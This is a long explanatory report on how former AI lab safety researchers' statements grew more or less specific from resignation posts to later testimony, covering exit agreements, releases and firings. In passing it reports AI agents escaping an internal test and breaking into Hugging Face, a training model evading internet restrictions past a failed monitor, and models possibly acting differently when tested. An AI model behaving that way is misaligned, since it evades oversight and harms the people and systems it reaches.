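# How former AI lab researchers' accounts changed from resignation statements to later testimony

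## What the record consists of and how to measure detail

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, some of their researchers have left and said publicly that safety concerns were part of the reason. Many gave only brief explanations at first, in a social media post or a farewell message to colleagues. Some later said much more to journalists, to legislators or in court.

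The rules on speaking out changed between the resignation statements and the later testimony. In May 2024 OpenAI began releasing former staff from contract terms that had forbidden them to criticise the company, and lawmakers later started to write protections for AI whistleblowers. People may have said more because they were allowed to, but people also say more when a senator asks them a direct question, when a lawyer can make them answer, or when something new has happened. Some had already said nearly everything when they left. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing who spoke, under what conditions, and what counts as saying more.

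### The people and their teams

Most of the people in the record worked at OpenAI, several of them on one of two teams that OpenAI disbanded in 2024. According to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*, the Superalignment team worked on technology to control and steer AI far more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded it in May, a year after announcing it. The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the world could manage AI that equals or surpasses human intellect. OpenAI disbanded it in October, when its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition Saunders (2024) quoted to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*.

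William Saunders worked on Superalignment and resigned in February 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in April. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led Superalignment together and resigned in May. Rosie Campbell, who left later, worked on the AGI Readiness team.

The recent cases come largely from other labs. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026, including Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind that June, after the company signed a Pentagon deal that he opposed. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on 9 September 2026. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) credits that post with a surge of public attention to AI risk. The record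 also includes researchers who were fired. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) covered a letter in which twenty House Democrats pressed OpenAI over its firing of safety researchers.

### Eight settings, and what each one does to an answer

A resignation post and a deposition are very different kinds of statement, even when the same person made both. For each kind, the table shows who chooses the subject, whether the speaker is under oath, and who can challenge what is said. It divides court filings into briefs and declarations because they differ on these points.

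| Kind of statement | Who chooses the subject | Under oath? | Who can challenge the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First statement (the earliest public explanation for leaving) | The person leaving | No | Anyone can reply, but nobody can require an answer |
| Interview | The journalist asks, and the speaker can decline | No | The journalist, who can also put the claim to the company |
| Open letter | The drafters, with whatever wording the signatories will accept | No | The company and critics, in public |
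| Essay | The author | No | Readers, in public |
| Testimony to legislators | The committee, though witnesses write their own opening statements | Sometimes | Legislators, usually in short turns |
| Court filing: amicus brief (from people who are not parties to the case) | The people filing it, within the issues of the case | No | The parties, in writing |
| Court filing: declaration (a written statement of fact) | Usually a party's lawyers, together with the witness | Penalty of perjury | The other side, in writing or by questioning the witness later |
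| Deposition (questioning by lawyers before trial) | The lawyers | Yes | Lawyers for each side |
| Trial testimony | The side that calls the witness, then the opposing side | Yes | The opposing side's lawyers, in front of the judge |

People who choose their own subject may have aims besides explaining. Leike ended his thread with a message to the colleagues he was leaving, urging them to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" (Fortune, 2024). Because a farewell serves several purposes, a missing fact is weak evidence that something prevented the writer from giving it. Open letters have a different limitation. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter with more than 1,100 signatories from frontier labs, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. A text that so many people can sign is unlikely to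 contain much that only a few of them know.

Interviews put some pressure on both sides, but a journalist cannot force either to provide a number. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo described a wave of departures from the company. OpenAI did not respond at first, then sent a statement saying it was proud of its safety record. The article included no company figure to compare with Kokotajlo's.

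Legislators have more power. *Senate Committee Hearings* (Heitshusen, Congressional Research Service, 2017) explains that a Senate committee must invite a witness to testify, and can issue a subpoena (a legal order to appear) to a reluctant one. Witnesses usually file written testimony at least a day ahead, summarise it aloud and then take questions, often in rounds of five minutes per senator. Senators can send further questions in writing afterwards. Most committees rarely require an oath at hearings about legislation.

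The hearing where Saunders appeared, on 17 September 2024, was an exception. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) records the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, swearing in the witnesses "as is our custom". The senators could have challenged the witnesses, but they opened the hearing supportively. Blumenthal introduced the panel as "experts of conscience and conviction", and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, thanked them for being willing to speak up.

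*It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Coxon testified voluntarily to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026, while the council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Turner. The subpoenas don't imply that they were reluctant, since both had been talking publicly for months or years. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed to appear under oath, according to *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, and *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the council's speaker planned to go to court over it.

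An oath adds less to the legal risk of lying than one might think, judging by the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024). Perjury in a federal proceeding carries up to five years in prison, but so does knowingly lying to a congressional investigation without an oath. Courts do not treat an answer as perjury if it is misleading but literally true, or if the witness honestly misremembered. An oath therefore discourages witnesses from inventing details much more than it encourages them to volunteer details. Prosecutors can sometimes convict a person for two sworn statements that cannot both be true, without proving which one is false, but this would not apply to an unsworn resignation post that contradicts later testimony.

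A lawyer who keeps asking questions does draw out facts. Under Rule 30 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers examine and cross-examine a deposition witness much as they would at trial. If someone objects, the deposition officer notes the objection and the questioning continues.

Trials add a complication because somebody with a stake in the answers picks the witnesses. The most relevant trial is *Musk v. OpenAI*, in which Musk, a co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. His lawyers called Campbell to describe her safety work (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The court also heard recorded testimony from OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). The trial opened on 27 April 2026 (Associated Press, 2026) and ended three weeks later. The jury found that Musk had sued too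 late and did not reach the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Its role was only advisory, but the judge accepted the verdict (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). The witnesses were questioned under oath, but the verdict did not vindicate or discredit what they said about safety.

### A yardstick for detail

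A checkable detail is a claim that names an event, date, number, document, person or procedure and that someone else could confirm or refute. A later account is more specific than an earlier one only if it adds checkable detail.

An imaginary researcher writes on leaving, "I lost confidence in leadership." A year later, the researcher tells a committee, "On 4 March the company released Model K, although nobody had carried out the misuse review that its launch policy required." Nobody can refute the first statement, because it describes a state of mind. The second could be refuted in several ways. The release date may be wrong, the policy may not have required a review, or the company may produce the minutes of the review. The yardstick measures how open a claim is to being proved wrong, so a claim can score highly and still be false.

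A gloomier forecast does not count as added detail. Coxon told the New York council that humanity losing control of AI was "more likely than not", and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". No document or colleague could confirm either forecast today, even though Turner's includes a number. Stronger opinions do not count either. Someone who writes "concerned" in a post and then says "reckless" in an interview has expressed a harsher judgment without adding information.

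Facts already in public are harder to sort, because they can sound new when a former insider repeats them under subpoena. At the New York hearing, Kokotajlo cited an incident OpenAI had already disclosed, in which AI agents escaped an internal OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Turner's testimony is a clearer example. He told the council that he had sent Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop the Pentagon deal. The named recipient and page count make this claim highly checkable. But as Stan notes, Turner had first described the episode in his July essay on leaving. The detail should therefore be credited to the essay, since repeating it to a legislature may make it more credible but doesn't make it more specific.

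Some claims are borderline. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI could check that against its staff lists, but the answer would depend on who counts as working on AGI safety, and an outsider could verify only part of it. The claim passes the test for detail, with those weaknesses noted. Coxon's remark that lab staff no longer check AI-written code "that carefully" mostly fails because it gives no team, period or error rate.

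Written Senate testimony also has room for facts that a short post does not, so some growth in detail would be expected even if no contract had restricted what people could say earlier. People who gave names and documents at the outset had less left to add, so a lack of new detail in their later accounts is not a sign that something silenced them.

### The contract terms in plain words

A non-disparagement clause bars a person from criticising the company, even if the criticism is true or based on public information. A confidentiality agreement bars them from revealing non-public company information, whether or not it makes the company look bad. Vested equity is shares or share-like units in the company that an employee has already earned.

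OpenAI's exit paperwork combined all three. Willison (2024) reproduced Vox's account that departing employees faced a lifelong ban on criticizing the company and could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign or broke the terms. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity but said the company had never used it. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that within a week of the Vox story, the company was notifying former employees that it would no longer hold them to the non-disparagement clause.

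A release of that kind lifts the ban on criticism but not the duty of confidentiality. A former researcher can then safely say "The leadership is reckless," but perhaps not the sentence about Model K, because the date of a skipped internal review is the sort of information a confidentiality agreement covers. If the releases were the main cause of the change, harsher opinions should have followed more readily than checkable detail. Whistleblower protection bars retaliation for reporting certain matters, which can include confidential ones, to certain recipients, but it may not cover a public post.

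### Turning points, May 2024 to autumn 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Leike posts his reasons for leaving OpenAI. Fortune notes a Bloomberg report the same day that OpenAI has dissolved Superalignment. Vox's account of the exit agreements is also in circulation |
| 23 May 2024 | OpenAI tells former staff that it will not cancel vested equity, and Bloomberg News reports that it is releasing most of them from non-disparagement terms |
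| June 2024 | Current and former lab staff publish an open letter asking for a right to warn the public |
| 17 September 2024 | Saunders testifies to a US Senate subcommittee |
| October 2024 | OpenAI disbands AGI Readiness and Brundage leaves |
| April 2025 | Former OpenAI staff file an amicus brief in *Musk v. OpenAI* |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, a law on frontier AI that includes whistleblower protection and takes effect in January 2026 |
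| October 2025 | Lawyers question Sutskever in a deposition for *Musk v. OpenAI* |
| February 2026 | Safety researchers leave OpenAI and Anthropic, Sharma among them |
| 27 April to 18 May 2026 | *Musk v. OpenAI* goes to trial, and Musk loses because he sued too late |
| July 2026 | Turner publishes his essay on leaving Google DeepMind |
| 9 September 2026 | Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
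| 5 October 2026 | Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner testify to the New York City Council |
| October 2026 | Twenty House Democrats ask OpenAI to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin reports |

### The people who are missing

A first statement can be compared with a later one only for people who made both. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that around fourteen AGI safety staff left OpenAI within months in 2024. He told Goldman that the departures were not coordinated and looked more like "people sort of individually giving up", but he could not speak to everyone's reasons. Some may have had grave worries, and others a better job offer. The exit terms made a former employee's silence especially hard to interpret. According to Vox, even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, so people it kept quiet could not say that it had.

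The people who spoke twice are not a random sample. Committees, reporters and litigants look for witnesses who have something to add, which biases the available pairs of accounts towards those that gained detail. Committees, reporters and litigants also look for people with an audience. Lichtenberg put Coxon's post at over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly 1 million for Sharma's, but argued that reach is no evidence of credibility. Coxon testified in New York less than four weeks after posting.

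Some accounts are not public. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reported that before the New York hearing the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". Anyone who did so confidentially may have given the council dates, documents and names, but would look to outsiders like someone who left and never said more.

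## What researchers said first, when leaving

On 15 May 2024 Jan Leike announced his departure from OpenAI in a two-word post, "I resigned". Two days later he gave his reasons in a fairly long thread on X. The thread counts as his first statement because the post explained nothing, but the gap between them shows why it is risky to read too much into a delay. OpenAI did not start releasing former staff from non-disparagement terms until the following week, so a release cannot have prompted the thread, and Leike may simply have wanted time to write it.

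### Leike and Sharma

Leike's central charge, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024), was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities and that the disagreement had reached a "breaking point". Almost nobody could check these serious accusations, because Leike did not name a product that OpenAI had put ahead of safety, a safety process that it had neglected, or the decision that led to the breaking point. Even his colleagues would have struggled to prove or refute what he wrote.

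Leike's complaint about computing resources came closer to being checkable. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", meaning the processing power that experiments need, and that its research was getting harder to do. In July 2023, OpenAI had publicly promised the team's research 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike didn't say what share the team actually got, so only OpenAI, which presumably knows who uses its machines, could check his complaint against that promise.

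Altman replied on X that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike's criticism was so general that Altman could easily agree with it. If Leike had written that OpenAI launched a particular model before finishing a particular test, Altman would have had to confirm it, deny it or avoid answering.

Some of the difference between first statements is probably personal. Sutskever led the same team as Leike and resigned the same week, yet his farewell expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Nolan (2025) reports that eight months later he had still not publicly criticised the company's approach to safety. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May. His later statements about OpenAI have to be read with that move in mind, since working for a competitor gives a person both a motive to criticise and a reason to be tactful.

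Sharma's February 2026 letter is even harder to check. Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned on leaving that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* called the letter cryptic and said he had not specified why he was leaving. He came closest to giving a reason when he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He also wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, according to Tech Brew (2026), and the peril he had in mind went beyond AI.

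Sharma's letter described no incident, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic had released something it should have held back or whether Sharma meant the compromises of any busy workplace. Anthropic could not have refuted the letter for the same reason.

Sharma announced that he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. He may well turn down interviews for that reason, not because of a contract, so any silence from him would be poor evidence of legal pressure on former researchers.

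### Hitzig and Robinson

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in the same week as Sharma and explained why in a *New York Times* essay on 11 February 2026, objecting to the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew's summary, Hitzig argued that users had confided in the chatbot on an unprecedented scale, leaving OpenAI with an "archive of human candor". Hitzig compared the company's path to Facebook's. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, but Hitzig expected the financial incentives the company was creating for itself to weaken those promises.

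Hitzig's forecast differs from a percentage chance of an AI takeover because it identifies a product decision, two company promises and a mechanism that might break them, and because part of it can be checked over time. Anyone who uses ChatGPT can see whether the ads still carry labels, although finding out whether advertisers influence the answers would take careful testing or internal documents.

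Hitzig's argument centred on facts that OpenAI had announced itself, so it could be very specific without disclosing anything secret. A confidentiality agreement would not have prevented Hitzig from making the main point, but the non-disparagement clause in OpenAI's old exit papers would have barred anyone who had signed it from doing so.

David Robinson made a broader criticism in his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which *The Atlantic* published on 3 October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company. He had helped to draft its Preparedness Framework, the procedure it uses to assess whether new models could cause severe harm, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. These claims about his role can be checked, and they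 show that he was close to the process he was criticising.

A company's culture is very hard to check, so the essay depends on how Robinson tied the word to events. He started with OpenAI's "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quoted his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Robinson argued that at some point a failure could be too large for anyone to learn from it and try again.

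The fullest account of Robinson's examples is in Chinese, in 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He then described how, after OpenAI had tightened its security, a model in training got around the restrictions on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, as it was designed to do. He also said that a configuration error at Anthropic had switched off one of the company's own protections. He quoted Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier, on the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future.

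Most of this was public before Robinson wrote his essay. OpenAI had reported the second failure itself, and Anthropic had acknowledged its error, so the essay scores lower on the yardstick than it first appears to. One claim does seem to have come from the inside. Robinson wrote that in three and a half years he never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. OpenAI could respond by identifying such a colleague, but that wouldn't disprove the claim, because Robinson might never have met them.

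He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to a disaster. He also thought they needed a better science of alignment before building much stronger models, partly because a model may already be able to recognise when it is being tested and behave differently.

OpenAI told Reuters that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, noted that OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new Astra model that same week after it failed the company's own safety tests. This supports OpenAI's claim that it holds models back, but it doesn't settle Robinson's complaint about relying on catching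 failures after they occur. The two incidents he described happened during OpenAI's own training and testing, so a decision not to launch would have come too late to prevent them.

Some readers criticized Robinson instead of the argument. 爱范儿 collected comments from X and the forum Hacker News, where people complained that yet another employee had found a conscience after getting rich. They proposed that everyone who writes such an essay should disclose how much company stock they hold and have sold. Others answered that people without money rarely dare to speak. Such a disclosure would help readers judge motive, but it would not help them determine whether the monitoring system shut the model down.

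A week later, Robinson again called OpenAI's culture "broken" in a radio interview with Simon (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

### The firings at OpenAI in October 2026

Unlike Leike, Sharma, Hitzig and Robinson, who spoke on their own initiative, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni were responding to public allegations. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news that OpenAI had fired the three safety staff, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The three responded a week later.

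On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI, and also posted it on X. The letter opened with what each of them had worked on. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, when OpenAI brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's safety cases programme and had coined the word "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown in AI development.

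Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety had called him into a meeting and told him that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the reason was how he had communicated with METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quoted him as saying that nobody told him which messages were at fault or when he had sent them, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, the three added that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies in force at the time. This defence is that the rules were unsettled, and it leaves open the possibility that OpenAI could point to a particular message that broke a particular rule.

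Balesni's case is similar but involves more people. He said that in his exit call OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any. According to the letter, he had been organising work between companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that people can follow what a model is doing, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes out. By his account, he had discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Those managers and board members could confirm or contradict him. He also concedes that he passed materials to outsiders, and what those materials still contained remains in question.

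Wang wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email, an accusation that did not involve outside groups. Her account is the easiest of the three to check because it is mostly a sequence of small technical events. She said she had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT did not. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own and did not show which inbox each was meant for. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. If this is right, there should be timestamped records of both requests to IT and the message to the executive. Wang acknowledges opening the email but disputes how OpenAI interpreted it.

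The three also jointly denied being the source for an article in *The Information* about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the article had damaged their own work on limiting such designs. They said they had not told the press about their dismissals, and that they had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo but OpenAI had never raised it with them. These denials refer to real events but are difficult to confirm. Probably only the journalist or the actual source could clear the three.

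They were more careful about OpenAI's motive in the letter than on X. In the letter, they wrote that the firings had frightened their former colleagues and that norms inside the company seemed to be shifting. On X, Balesni called the firing "pretextual" and said OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. This is their most serious allegation, and it is no easier to check than Leike's remark about "shiny products", because it concerns what OpenAI's managers were thinking.

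OpenAI responded on X the next day, saying that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It alleged to Fortune a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

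None of these replies gives a date, a document, a recipient or the text of a policy. By that standard, OpenAI's account of the firings is general and the researchers' account is specific, although people who leave are usually the ones criticized for being vague. This doesn't show that the researchers are telling the truth, because employers often have legal and decent reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, just as people who resign may have reasons to keep a farewell short. The researchers also chose which details to publish, and NPR reported that none of them responded to its interview requests. METR declined to comment on the firings.

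In a post reported by 爱范儿, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until he left in July, said he did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he thought it mattered a great deal what kind of information the three had supposedly mishandled, since only that could show whether such a drastic step was justified.

OpenAI said its policies were "clear", but the researchers said the company was still working out the policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they were doing the work. A dated copy of the rules would do much to show who is right about Korbak. The two accounts of the number of violations are easier to reconcile. Korbak said he heard only one reason, while OpenAI said each person had broken policy more than once. Both would be true if OpenAI had found other violations and not told him.

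The researchers asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They also asked it not to go ahead with developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations, but the researchers feared it would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. Outsiders will be able to see whether METR keeps its access.

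### Why some first statements were specific

| Who | How they left | Form | What someone else could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Resigned | Thread on X | The team's share of computing power, but only from OpenAI's records |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Resigned | Letter | Nothing about his reasons |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | Resigned | Newspaper essay | The advertising plan and OpenAI's promises about it |
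| Robinson, October 2026 | Resigned | Magazine essay | The safety failures he cited, his role, the professional backgrounds of OpenAI's staff |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026 | Fired | Letter and posts on X | Meetings, requests to IT, managers' approval, the policies in force |

Dismissal seems to have changed the type of detail in the statements, but it can't fully explain why some were specific, since Hitzig and Robinson resigned and were specific too. They could make their case largely from public facts. Korbak, Wang and Balesni were answering accusations about their own conduct, and they could only usefully answer an accusation about an email with facts about that email. If OpenAI had let them go quietly, they might have written something closer to Sharma's letter.

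Longer statements were not always more specific. Sharma wrote a whole letter without describing an incident. Korbak's post on X was only a few sentences long, but it described a meeting, the role of the person who called it and the guard who took his badge. Brundage wrote a long essay when he left OpenAI in October 2024 and avoided singling the company out over cutting corners on safety. Having an editor may matter more than having space. A newspaper or magazine editor who reads that a company's culture is broken will probably ask for an example, and nobody asks that of a person posting on X. This is a guess, but Hitzig and Robinson both went through an editor, and both were specific.

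How specific a resignation statement is depends partly on the complaint. A researcher who objects to a single policy has to say what the policy is, but a general loss of trust may have built up over dozens of meetings that would each seem minor alone. Leike, Sharma and Robinson all described something like this, though by October 2026 Robinson could cite safety failures that OpenAI had already admitted. Leike had no comparable public incident to cite in May 2024. To be as specific as Robinson, he would have had to describe internal incidents, which a confidentiality agreement might well have covered.

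The timing of the releases also fits the pattern. Leike wrote six days before reports that OpenAI was releasing former staff from contract terms, and everyone in the table who left OpenAI later was more specific than he was. But much else changed at OpenAI between 2024 and 2026, and there are too few statements to separate the effect of the contract terms from the rest. Sharma wrote the vaguest statement of all in 2026, when leaving a different company. Leike criticised OpenAI's leadership in public when former staff who did so could still lose their vested equity under its exit papers.

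## The exit agreements and the releases from them

The most important condition of leaving OpenAI was in the papers staff agreed to when they joined, which required anyone who left to sign a "general release of claims" within 60 days. If they didn't, their "profit participation units" would be "cancelled and reduced to zero". OpenAI paid staff partly in these units, its version of shares, and many earned more from them than from their salary.

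Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, explained the arrangement in posts that Mowshowitz (2024) reproduced in *OpenAI: Exodus*. In a general release, people usually give up only the right to sue over past events, and nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had thought much about the line about a release. OpenAI asked for much more in the document it gave them when they left.

### What leavers had to sign

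The release was a long contract that included a non-disparagement clause, compulsory arbitration and limits on recruiting OpenAI's staff. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong that tried to establish who had signed, quoted its main terms. Signers promised to keep the agreement itself "completely confidential" forever, and not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party. Anyone who broke these terms was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

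Piper thought that a former employee could break the agreement just by telling a friend that an OpenAI research paper was poor. That is arguable, because the clause covers statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", which hardly describes a complaint to a friend but could more easily describe a critical thread on X. One signatory, evidently Beth Barnes, who went on to lead research at the AI evaluator METR, commented under the LessWrong post that a ban on true and reasonable criticism had seemed too absurd to be what the clause meant. A more anxious signatory facing unlimited damages might not have wanted to test that interpretation.

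The joining papers allowed 60 days to sign, but the deadline was seven days in the two cases where Vox reviewed it. When one departing employee asked for another week, OpenAI replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, OpenAI warned that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". A person who drafts employment agreements professionally told Mowshowitz that 21 days would have been unremarkable but seven was highly unusual. Mowshowitz (2024) added in *OpenAI: Fallout* that OpenAI always extended the deadline when people held out, but anyone who signed within the seven days would not have known that.

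The deadlines also affect how to read the earliest statements. Leike criticised OpenAI two days after announcing his resignation, so he may not have signed an exit agreement yet.

When one departing employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat. In new documents, it warned that people who did not sign "will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Because OpenAI is a private company, staff can sell their units only at these events, which it organises occasionally. The employee would have kept units worth a great deal on paper but had no way to sell them. As Vox pointed out, OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

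The founding documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity also allowed it to reduce a person's vested units to zero if it dismissed them, and gave it complete discretion over who took part in tender offers. Altman signed these documents on 10 April 2023. In his apology of 18 May 2024, he said he had not known about the provision on cancelling equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

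Altman's signature proves only that he had the chance to know, since chief executives sign many documents. Mowshowitz found the denial implausible because lawyers rarely add such an unusual term to a contract without instructions. He also noted that OpenAI's documents still contained this type of language on 29 April 2024, when, by Kwon's account, the company had probably already noticed the problem.

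*Non-Disparagement Canaries* estimated that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements. Such agreements went back to at least 2017, though a former employee from that year explained that the early ones did not threaten equity because OpenAI was then purely a non-profit and had none to give. A person close to the company told Piper they knew of nobody who had refused to sign before Daniel Kokotajlo. But the LessWrong post listed Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger as free of the terms, either because they had not signed or because OpenAI had never asked them to. A former employee's silence therefore does not show that they signed. Saunders, for example, answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit, which could reflect a contract, ordinary discretion or a wish to be left alone.

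It isn't clear whether the agreements would have held up in court. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that a contract normally requires each side to give something, and that OpenAI gave departing employees only equity they had already earned. If OpenAI would never have taken that equity away, as Altman now said, then the employees had received nothing in return for their silence. Another commenter replied that a good legal argument does not guarantee a win. Few people want to spend years and a lot of money on a lawsuit, particularly against a company that controls when they can sell their shares.

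### The release of May 2024

Vox published its first story on 17 May 2024. Over the next eleven weeks, OpenAI made several promises that differed in what they covered.

| Date | Audience | What OpenAI promised | What it left unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | The public, in Altman's post on X | It would not take back vested equity. Worried former staff could contact Altman | Anyone who had signed and did not contact him |
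| 22 May | Vox | It would release former staff from non-disparagement obligations unless these were mutual | Who had mutual agreements |
| 23 May | Former staff, by message | It would not cancel vested units or enforce non-disparagement terms | Access to share sales and, for some people, the secrecy clause |
| 31 July | Five US senators, by letter | It had voided the non-disparagement terms and would enforce only mutual ones | Access to share sales |
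| 1 August | The public, in Altman's post on X | It had voided the non-disparagement terms and the provisions for cancelling equity | Mutual agreements, which he did not mention |

OpenAI sent former staff at least two versions of the release message. In one, it wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which seems to cover the whole contract, including the promise to keep it secret. In the other, it released the recipient only from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". A former employee from 2017 noticed that the narrower release let them criticise OpenAI but not reveal that they had ever promised not to. They wrote to the human resources department for permission to mention the agreement and got it. Others may have read their own messages the same way and kept quiet.

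Some people also doubted that the messages were legally binding. Barnes pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, and OpenAI had sent an email. Mowshowitz objected to the word "intend", because a company can change its intentions. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been under one of the agreements, was less worried. He thought some legal ambiguity remained, but that OpenAI would have looked extremely bad if it had enforced an agreement. By August the company had also told the press and the Senate that the terms were void, so it would have had to contradict itself in public to go back on the release.

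Bloomberg News reported that the release covered "a majority of past employees", which raised suspicion that OpenAI had left out the people with the most to say. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* found only five people who had publicly confirmed their release, and some commenters took the low number as a bad sign.

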